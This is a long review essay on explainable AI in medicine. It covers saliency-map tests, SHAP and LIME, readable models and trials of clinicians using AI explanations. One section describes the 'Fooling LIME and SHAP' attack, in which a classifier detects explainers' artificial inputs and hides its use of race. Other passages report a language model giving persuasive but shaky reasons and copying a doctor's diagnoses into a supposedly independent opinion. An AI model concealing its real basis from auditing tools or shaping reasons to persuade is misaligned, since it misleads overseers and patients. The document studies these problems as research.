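A doctor could easily think the 4 points for blood pressure mean that the predicted risk would fall by 4 points if the patient's blood pressure were ordinary. In the table, hiding the blood pressure lowers the prediction by 5 points, and neither number shows what treating it would do for the patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem, which is that a complex model's scores can change sharply with small changes in the input. A user who sees only the scores can't tell whether the model is simple enough for the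 scores to be informative. The paper proposes that the provider attach a card stating how stable the scores are and which conclusions they support.

### Testing heat maps

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting from the top layer, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

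Plain GradCAM passed, so the study isn't evidence against heat maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Even a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' markings of ten findings. GradCAM did best overall, but its overlap with the markings was on average 26.6% lower than that of a separate group of radiologists. It was 76.2% lower for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes, yet the hottest point on the map fell inside the marked area only 35.7% of the time.

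This comparison measures whether a map is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not whether it is faithful. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match could mean that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. If a network relied on the portable scanner's mark from the earlier example, a faithful map would highlight the mark. That map would score badly against the radiologists but would be very useful. Even Rudin, who opposes explaining complex models after the fact, thinks an explanation would have exposed that kind of error.

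To separate the two possibilities, researchers need to know where the network's information came from. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) met this requirement in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, using about 45,000 brain scans. In the simplest tests, they trained networks to predict a measurement of one brain region, after adjusting the measurement so that no other region carried information about it. When they removed that region from the scans, the networks' predictions became almost worthless, which confirmed that the networks had relied on it.

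GradCAM's maps were often diffuse or in the wrong place. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, another widely used method, highlighted large areas unrelated to the prediction. SmoothGrad, which averages a simple sensitivity map over many noisy copies of the image, was consistently accurate. On ordinary photographs, however, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two.

GradCAM passed the randomisation test and beat six rivals on chest X-rays, but it failed on brain scans. A hospital that wants to show heat maps to its doctors needs to test them on its own kind of image, because it can't judge their accuracy by eye. In patients with multiple sclerosis, Siegel and colleagues found that one method showed a network relying more on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles than it did in healthy people, while another showed it relying on them less.

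### Scores that hide race, and scores that disagree

Feature scores have their own weakness because they rely on altered records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier, built with data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, that rated people as high-risk purely because they were Black. The researchers then added a detector for the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. The system used race when it detected a real defendant, but switched to an irrelevant feature the researchers had invented when it detected an artificial record.

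LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the researchers used two irrelevant features. That attack was also less exact, because the disguised system matched the original classifier's predictions only 91% of the time. Researchers have since tried to make the scores harder to manipulate, including in *SHLIME* (2025).

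Few developers would do this, but the attack matters when a vendor has to convince a court or regulator that its product is fair. It also suggests a problem with the scores for models built in good faith. Filling gaps in a record with other patients' values can produce records that would never occur, such as a small child with an 80-year-old's prescriptions. The model wasn't trained on such records, so its outputs for them are unpredictable, and the scores depend partly on those outputs.

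SHAP and LIME also often disagree with each other. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared one to four of their top five features, depending on the model and disease stage. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and a third method on diabetes data and found that no two rankings correlated above 0.11. But in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of eye movements, the SHAP and LIME rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.83 for three complex models. For a single decision tree, the only model in the study that a person might have read directly, the correlation was only 0.24.

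The two methods measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A list headed "main factors" therefore depends partly on which software the hospital bought.

Clinicians may not mind much if two explanation methods disagree. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors matched that sign. The clinicians were not greatly concerned, provided the alert was accurate. They would assess the patient anyway. One senior nurse said that an alert deserved attention even if the explanation was "not that great".

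If two conflicting explanations lead to the same visit to the bedside, neither is doing much for that decision. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show whether a convincing list of factors would have led anyone to accept a false alarm. The clinicians also tended to trust explanations that fitted their own thinking, which is again a preference for the plausible. One senior doctor worried that factors shown out of context could make a clinician less certain. (The next section covers experiments on what explanations do to clinicians' decisions.)

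### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes work should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of complex models with separate explanations. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

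An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, and a defendant might then hear that the system rated them high-risk because they are Black, although the model never used race.

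The first part of this argument proves less than it seems to. Jacovi and Goldberg require only that an explanation be faithful enough for its use, and a heat map that reliably shows when a model relies on scanner marks could meet that standard. Rudin's case is much stronger where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, because the hospital or court then gains nothing by accepting an approximate explanation.

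Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found a short set of rules with similar error rates on the Broward County data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check every input to these rules. If 1% of the 130 entries on COMPAS questionnaires had typing errors, most questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

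COMPAS is secret, though, and not necessarily complicated. Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it, so the comparison is better evidence about trade secrets than about complex machine learning. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

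### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another system, which learned readable rules from the data, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

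Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A tool that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent home people who needed that aggressive treatment to survive.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew several ways to correct it but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, because they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

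Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. The model gives each feature its own curve, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds a few terms for pairs of features. It sums these contributions and converts the total to a probability. The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could remove it by redrawing one curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The original project had missed both effects.

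This kind of model accurately shows how it reaches a prediction, but the inference can still be bad. It correctly shows that asthma lowers the *predicted* risk, and a doctor has to know why that is dangerous. SHAP scores might well have revealed the asthma effect in a neural network too, but with the readable model, doctors can go through every curve and know that nothing else contributes to the prediction.

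The simple models lost little or no accuracy in Caruana and colleagues' tests. The figures below are AUCs, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not.

| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves plus pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
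| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

These results support Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth for data made up of meaningful, recorded facts. But they don't settle the question, because the 1990s project had a second dataset on which the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, and Caruana and colleagues didn't test their newer model on it. A model can also be too large to read in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays.

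Simple models perform much worse than deep networks on images. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains there, but argues that developers can make them somewhat easier to interpret without losing accuracy. *MedicalPatchNet* attempts this with a chest X-ray classifier that works on separate patches of the image. Simple models built from rules or curves cannot do the open-ended work of a language model, such as answering the clinician's question about the newborn.

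A hospital that wants a risk score based on a few dozen recorded facts can often get a true account of how the score was produced, so it has little reason to use a system that must decline to give one. For an image classifier, the hospital should present a heat map as an account of how the system reached its result only if the heat-map method has passed a test with a known answer on that kind of image.

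## Do explanations help clinicians and patients catch the system's mistakes?

A doctor or patient who reads an AI system's reasons might notice a flaw in them and reject a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this by asking people to diagnose cases using a sometimes-wrong system, both with and without its explanations. In several of these experiments, explanations raised average accuracy. But they rarely made people better at rejecting wrong answers, and written explanations made lay people worse at it.

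Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a system gets 80 cases in 100 right, and an explanation makes users more willing to accept all of its answers. Their accuracy will rise on those 80 cases and fall on the other 20. Their average will probably improve, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, means following a system's output when it is wrong, so it appears only in the cases the system gets wrong.

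### Explaining a biased model

In a randomised trial across 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

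Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even if the true gain were 7.2 points, the clinicians would still have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

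Explanations should have helped here, because a true account of the model would expose a systematic bias. But image-based explanations highlight parts of an image without showing how the network used them, so the clinicians may have had little information to help them notice the bias. The trial is therefore evidence against one common kind of explanation, and written reasons need to be tested separately.

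### Lay people and written reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written reasons on 623 people with no medical background. Each person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier also gave a prediction for each photograph and was right on 10 of the 12. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. The others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images.

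The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had the AI's help.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, and Columbia DBMI's summary of that version, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives matching values of about 13% and 21% for written reasons.

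The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in persuasiveness. Written reasons still had the best average, a gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate system, the same explanations could have lowered the average. Written reasons did more harm than the bare prediction by a margin that was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

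In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V then wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, a standard warning sign. According to the researchers, GPT-4V rarely invented signs in its explanations, but it often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist could look at the mole and disagree, but a lay person who has just learned that asymmetry is suspicious will probably look for it and see it.

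People also had trouble judging the quality of explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation, and when the AI was right, lay people's preference for written reasons over the other formats was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists rated poorly. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so those who were misled were less likely to doubt their answers.

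The task was artificial in ways that matter for patients. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, there was no medical history to consider, and only two answers were possible. Someone worried about a real mole mostly needs to decide whether to see a doctor. The researchers also note that their prompt may have given GPT-4V a confident tone, and a more hesitant explanation might do less harm.

### Does medical training protect people?

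The same team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions drawn from a set of 34 and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average.

Physicians improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with written reasons, by 17.7. These averages match Zewe's report that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the experiment does not show that explanations reduced the physicians' improvement. The 8.1-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and its confidence interval ran from a 20.7-point advantage for the prediction alone to a 4.4-point advantage for written reasons.

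Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a firewall. But the physicians were right about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A wrong prediction could have moved many of them from one wrong diagnosis to another without changing their accuracy.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. The share who were "deferential" was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). The researchers applied this label to anyone who got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong. A student who ignored the AI but did not know the diseases would also get the label, so the comparison probably reflects knowledge as well as deference. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had been less accurate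 to begin with, since people who know less are more likely to meet the definition.

Written reasons did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test or ask a colleague.

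Other experiments found that wrong advice badly misled trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
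|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points. Real products may make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, which would reduce the total harm. Fewer mistakes could also make each one harder to catch, if users grow used to trusting the system.

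Training in using AI does not seem to be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

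Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large as the averages show.

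Qazi's trial can be useful as evidence about over-reliance, but it did not isolate the effect of explanations. Both groups saw reasons with each diagnosis, and the physicians might have followed a wrong diagnosis just as often, or more often, without them. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can only compare bad advice with good advice.

The primary care physicians in the skin study may have looked so much safer than everyone else because they had almost no accuracy to lose. Clinicians in the respiratory failure trial were right 73% of the time on their own, and the radiologists and Qazi's physicians did well when they had good advice, so they all had more room to get worse, and they did. If this is right, expertise gives some protection, but less than the skin study suggests.

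### Text, heat maps and both together

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared text and heat-map explanations in a single group of clinicians. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, aiming for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both.

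Across all the images, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the system was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both text and a heat map. Most still ranked text first or second of the four, and they judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the system with text, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate.

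Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Explanations that were largely correct but accompanied a wrong diagnosis were particularly misleading. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system when they saw one of these than when they saw no explanation.

A justification that a doctor can check may still be unsafe. The doctor could confirm most of its statements and then accept a diagnosis that those statements do not establish. To catch the mistake, the doctor also has to ask what else could explain the same findings, and a paragraph arguing for one diagnosis does not encourage that.

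Explanations helped when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. In those cases, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When explanation quality did not match the answer's correctness, a heat map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. It is somewhat encouraging that the system's wrong answers generally came with worse explanations. But the researchers chose cases to cover every level of explanation quality, so the trial cannot show how often a hospital would encounter helpful or misleading explanations.

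Explanations also took time to read. Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 43 seconds when they had both text and a heat map.

Specialists have done a little better with explanations that use their own vocabulary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Greater trust in a good system would raise average accuracy by itself, so the 2.8-point gain does not necessarily reflect better judgement.

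### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice, each in a different form: a standard answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

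The radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard answer. Those given the list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses do not support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. With the standard answer, they did so 30.6% of the time when its brief explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when the explanation was correct. Radiologists were therefore no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when they saw step-by-step reasons, though each figure is based on at most five cases.

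The larger difference appeared when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors. Radiologists followed 94.0% of those diagnoses when given step-by-step reasons and 81.2% when given the standard answer. With step-by-step reasons, they followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were wrong (94.0%) than when they were correct (90.8%), although mistakes in the steps would presumably have made a critical reader more doubtful. They may simply have recognised the right diagnosis.

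Part of the 7.2-point gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and the diagnoses were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard answer. That difference could improve the accuracy of radiologists who follow the advice by up to 5 points.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage by keeping only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect. This check is weak, because the percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy that high suggests that GPT-4 got nearly all of them right. Step-by-step reasons still did better in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for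 whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (P = 0.016). They may therefore have a modest benefit, but it is probably smaller than 7 points.

The standard answer also included some explanation, though it averaged 63 words against 189 for the step-by-step version. In the paper's example, about a woman with a mass in her blind right eye, the standard answer goes through the scan findings and explains why they point to a cancer that has spread. So the trial largely compared long explanations with short ones. The groups were also small, with between 23 and 30 radiologists in each. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience and other differences between participants, the step-by-step version's lead over the standard answer was no longer significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.081).

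### Lists of possible diagnoses

In the radiology trial, giving radiologists a list of alternative diagnoses discouraged doubt, although it ought to encourage it. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time, more than twice as often as with either of the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of other possibilities. They draw on older research showing that people who judge diagrams of possible faults tend to overlook whatever the diagram leaves out.

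Lists were more useful to doctors diagnosing diseases they seldom see. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients each from their admission records. The physicians gave a diagnosis first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

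Their scores rose significantly after the list, and the reasoning brought no significant further gain. The improvement came from the less experienced doctors and those in other specialties, who caught up with the blood specialists. They probably needed only the name of a rare disease, which they could then compare with the record themselves. The same may be true of the primary care physicians in the skin study, who gained more than 20 points from a prediction alone. However, the reasoning always came after the doctors had revised their answers once, so it had less room to help.

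When the right disease was missing from the list, the doctors' answers seldom improved, whether or not they read the reasoning. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that wrong output misleads physicians. But they counted answers that stayed the same together with answers that got worse, so a doctor who sensibly ignored a useless list would be counted with one who was misled by it. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 6 to nearly 5,900. The result does show that the reasoning did not help doctors reach the right diagnosis when the model had missed it.

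### Who should go first?

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. To test this, Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's output or to see the output straight away. The second group then reconsidered each case with the output hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

For both lay people and physicians, the accuracy of the second decision did not depend on whether they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their first. The order did seem to affect deference. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who read written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' defense against the AI's mistakes, and Zewe's article suggests making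 users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it here is weak. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points amounts to roughly four people. The measure of deference also has the flaw already described.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4, which gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two was not significant, but on the final diagnosis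 and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

The two studies are compatible. Everett's AI scored close to 90% when working alone, so doctors who relied on it usually got a good answer. Seeing the AI's answer first should help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong, so an average over mostly right answers will favour seeing it first. Everett and colleagues also report some harm. Among doctors who gave their own answer first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, though it rose in 52.

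Letting the doctor go first also caused a problem that the researchers noticed only afterwards. The AI in that group read the doctor's diagnoses before writing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Models in the hint tests similarly adopted an answer that the user had named. The doctor then seems to have a second opinion that agrees, but the system may only have copied the doctor's diagnoses.

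A hospital can avoid both problems by having the system analyse the case without seeing the doctor's view and holding back the result until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. The people who went first in the skin study worked this way, since the classifier saw only the photograph. In Everett's trial, the language model's second opinion was not independent of the doctors who went first, so the trial cannot show how an independent one would compare with seeing the AI's view first.

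### Warning clinicians about doubtful answers

A system can tell clinicians how far to trust an answer instead of giving reasons for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians who had training in AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT (this time version 5.1), and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors.

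One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a larger benefit than heat maps gave against the biased model in the respiratory failure trial, though the two trials differ too much to compare directly. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings only together, so it is unclear which of them worked. The score also covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. The ratings may have looked better than they would in a hospital, because the errors were planted rather than made by ChatGPT, and other models could probably spot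 them. Models with similar training may make the same genuine mistakes, and a panel of them would then give a wrong answer a green light.

### Persuasive reasons and false process accounts

None of these trials varied whether an explanation was faithful. In the skin study, the written reasons could not have been a reliable account of how the predictions were made, because GPT-4V was explaining a different network's predictions. The heat maps did come from that network, but they differ from text in so many other ways that comparing the two cannot show the effect of faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues distinguish between clinically correct and faithful explanations, and they measured only clinical correctness. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanations can be unfaithful, and so of little help in verifying its reasoning, but they did not check whether GPT-4's explanations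 were faithful.

The trials therefore measure how persuasive reasons affect people's decisions. They are a good reason for caution about fluent text, especially for patients. They do not show that a false account of how the system reached its answer does more harm than the same text honestly offered as a justification, or that a true account would have helped anyone catch an error.

Researchers could test this by training a chest X-ray classifier to rely on the portable scanner's mark in known cases, then showing the same results to three groups of radiologists. The first group would read a sentence saying that the classifier had relied on the mark. The second would read an equally long and confident sentence about a shadow on the lung. The third would read the sentence about the shadow, with a notice that it might not describe how the classifier had reached its result. If the first group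 rejected many more of the wrong results than the others, clinicians would have a strong reason to demand faithful explanations. If the third group rejected nearly as many as the first, a system could decline to explain its process without making its users less safe.

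## Can validated performance data take the place of an explanation?

A system that declines to explain how it reached an answer can still report how often its answers have proved right. A good record helps a clinician decide how much to trust the system more than an unreliable account of its process does, because researchers can check the record by counting. But the record has to come from patients like the clinician's own, and most AI devices on the US market have little published data of this kind. A record also can't replace a justification. If the diagnostic assistant is right about 85 newborns in 100, the clinician knows how much weight to give its answer, but not what else could explain this baby's heart defect.

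### The basic measures

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. To interpret a positive result, a clinician also needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients who take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

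| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Patients without the disease | 990 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 108, about 8% | 180 of 260, about 69% |

The positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence. A positive result that is probably right in a specialist clinic is probably a false alarm in a screening programme, where prevalence is lower. A vendor's figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to the other, and a clinician needs local figures or at least the local prevalence.

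A risk score can rank patients well, and so have a high AUC, even if its percentages are wrong. *Calibration* is how closely those percentages match actual outcomes. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk will turn out to have the disease.

How convincing all these figures are depends on where they come from. Developers usually test a system first on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. *External validation* uses patients from other places or times, and subgroup results show whether the system does worse for some patients, such as older people or one ethnic group. Even an accurate system may not help anyone, because clinicians may ignore its output or act on it badly. A randomised trial directly tests whether the system helps, and monitoring after release shows whether the earlier results still hold.

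### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is close to the best evidence of this kind. An AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without using AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They had randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. The table adds the detection rates from an earlier report, as given in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

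| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI. So the trial shows that a hospital can save a great deal of work without missing many more cancers, but not that AI reduces the number missed.

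The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but is easy to overrate. The published figures fit a definition of sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have caused harm. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and some may be overdiagnosis. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers report that comparison without a statistical test.

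The trial measured the radiologists and the AI working together, which is how the women are screened. Nobody needed to know how the network scored a mammogram to run the trial. This case fits well with the ethicist Alex John London's argument, discussed in the next section, that tested accuracy should come before explanation.

Other screening trials tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and cancer detection stayed about the same. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study of radiologists reading alone, detection rose by 13.8% with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the three results but advises readers not to use the pooled figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. A hospital would do better to use the trial that most resembles its own way of working.

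### A sepsis alarm

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it properly. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the first version in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

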